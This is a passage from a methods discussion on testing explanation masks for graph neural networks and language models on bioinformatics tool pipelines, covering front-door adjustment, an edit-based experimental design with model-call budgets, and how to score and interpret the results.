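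Gffcompare produces the evaluation and has to stay last, so only five rewired versions of this pipeline keep all ten nodes in one chain. Rewiring is therefore another test that needs many graphs.

### Distribution shift as a confounder

Wu and colleagues tried to correct for unfamiliar graphs instead of avoiding them. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), they treat the shift from complete graphs to fragments as a confounder, a hidden factor that distorts the apparent effect of a fragment on the prediction. They correct for it with front-door adjustment, a method from causal inference that estimates an effect through an intermediate step. As *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) explains, the intermediate step here is a graph that a second network generates from the fragment. In its general form, the adjustment is

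$$P(Y \mid do(G_s)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid G_s) \sum_{G'} P(Y \mid G^*, G')\,P(G')$$

where $Y$ is the prediction, $G_s$ is the fragment being tested, $G^*$ is a generated graph, and $G'$ runs over the possible fragments. The left side is the distribution of predictions if the investigator sets the fragment to $G_s$. In practice, the method builds several realistic graphs around the fragment, runs the model on them, and averages the results.

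"Confounder" is a debatable name for the shift. A confounder normally influences both the treatment and the outcome, but here the investigator chooses the edit and the edit causes the shift, so the shift looks more like a side effect. Whatever the name, averaging over realistic surroundings can reduce the influence of any one broken graph. But the result depends on the quality of the generator, and Wu and colleagues admit that errors in modelling the shift could make their evaluation less faithful.

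### A test for the transcript pipeline

No replacement is neutral, so a good test of the explanation by Wang and colleagues would combine several edits and repeat them on many pipelines. Wang and colleagues define a valid pipeline as one that starts from a database, gives each tool a file that an earlier step produced, and ends at an evaluation node. An investigator could use the same rules to collect other pipelines. Some should come from outside the BioToolKG knowledge graph, because the fine-tuned model may have memorized those inside it.

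Suppose the investigator finds 50 pipelines with four tools each, and trains the mask to remove exactly two tools and their edges. Each pipeline has six possible pairs of tools. One is the learned mask's choice, one contains the two tools with the most attention, and one contains the two with the least. Testing the removal of each of the six pairs covers these three choices and every random mask of the same size and type.

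Each prompt should list the nodes separately from the edges. The lines should appear in five random orders to balance position, and every edit should use the same five orders. Each edited prompt then gets five answers, one per order, and the intact graph gets ten.

| Prompt | Versions | Answers per version | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two tools removed | 6 | 5 | 30 |
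| One tool removed | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| One tool's label blanked | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| One tool's edges cut | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Total per pipeline | | | 100 |

Fifty pipelines need 5,000 calls per model, or 10,000 for the untuned and fine-tuned models together. LIME would need about as many to explain ten typical prompts, based on Rezaee and colleagues' figure. The investigator can record attention weights while the model answers the intact prompts, and training the mask adds no calls. Longer pipelines need more calls. A pipeline with six tools has 15 pairs and 18 single-tool edits, which brings its total to 175 calls.

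Choosing a mask by running the model would require extra calls. *RACE* (2026), a method for graph networks with several types of relation, deletes edges in batches and runs the model after each batch, then restores any edges it didn't need to delete. This ensures that the final edit changes the prediction. With a language model, the investigator would have to choose the mask using one set of answers and test it on another, because otherwise a poor mask could look good by chance.

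The main score should cover only the tools whose names remain after an edit. It can be the share of these tools that the model names when given the intact graph, minus the share it names after the edit. A score of 0.30 would mean that the share fell by 30 percentage points.

### Comparing within each pipeline

For each pipeline $g$, the investigator subtracts the average effect of the other five pairs from the effect of the learned mask:

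$$d_g = D_g(\text{learned}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\text{other pairs}} D_g$$

Some pipelines are easier to disrupt than others, but that affects both terms of $d_g$, so much of the variation cancels out. In an invented example where $d_g$ has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 over 50 pipelines, the standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.035. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.03 to 0.17, so a moderate advantage would be detectable.

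A single pipeline cannot give a p-value below 1/6, but counting how often the mask ranks first across 50 pipelines can. An uninformative mask would rank first on about eight of them by chance, and the probability of it ranking first on 14 or more is only 0.03. The learned mask could therefore do significantly better than chance even if it failed to rank first on most pipelines.

Both calculations assume that the pipelines are independent. If 40 of the 50 contain Samtools, the way the model handles that one tool could affect most of the results. The investigator should limit how often each tool appears, or at least check whether the result holds without the most common ones.

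The same comparison works for high-attention removal, and for the learned mask against high-attention removal directly. The investigator should choose one main comparison in advance. Different patterns of results would then support different readings:

| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| No edit has more effect than the variation between answers to the intact graph | The model relies little on the edited parts, or fills the gaps from memory |
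| All six pairs have similar, large effects | The model is sensitive to damage of this size, and the choice of tools matters little |
| The learned mask beats the other pairs and high-attention removal | The mask finds something that this attention rule misses |
| The learned mask and high-attention removal both beat the other pairs, but not each other | Both find important tools, and training the mask adds no clear benefit |
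| High-attention removal has more effect than low-attention removal | The attention rule contains information about what the model uses |
| Blanking a label matters more than cutting edges | The model depends more on the tool's name |
| Cutting edges matters more than blanking a label | The model depends more on the connections |
| Each of these has little effect alone, but full removal has a large one | The name and the connections can substitute for each other |
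| The learned mask has an advantage only in the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning changed which tools the model relies on |

The investigator can check whether broken graphs cause the effect by repeating the six pair edits with type-preserving swaps, which takes 30 more calls per pipeline. If the learned mask has the larger effect under both deletion and swapping, missing text is an unlikely explanation. If its advantage appears only under deletion, the mask may have selected the tools whose removal most damages the graph rather than those whose content the model uses. If its advantage appears only under swapping, the new names may be responsible, which the investigator can test with a second set of replacement tools.
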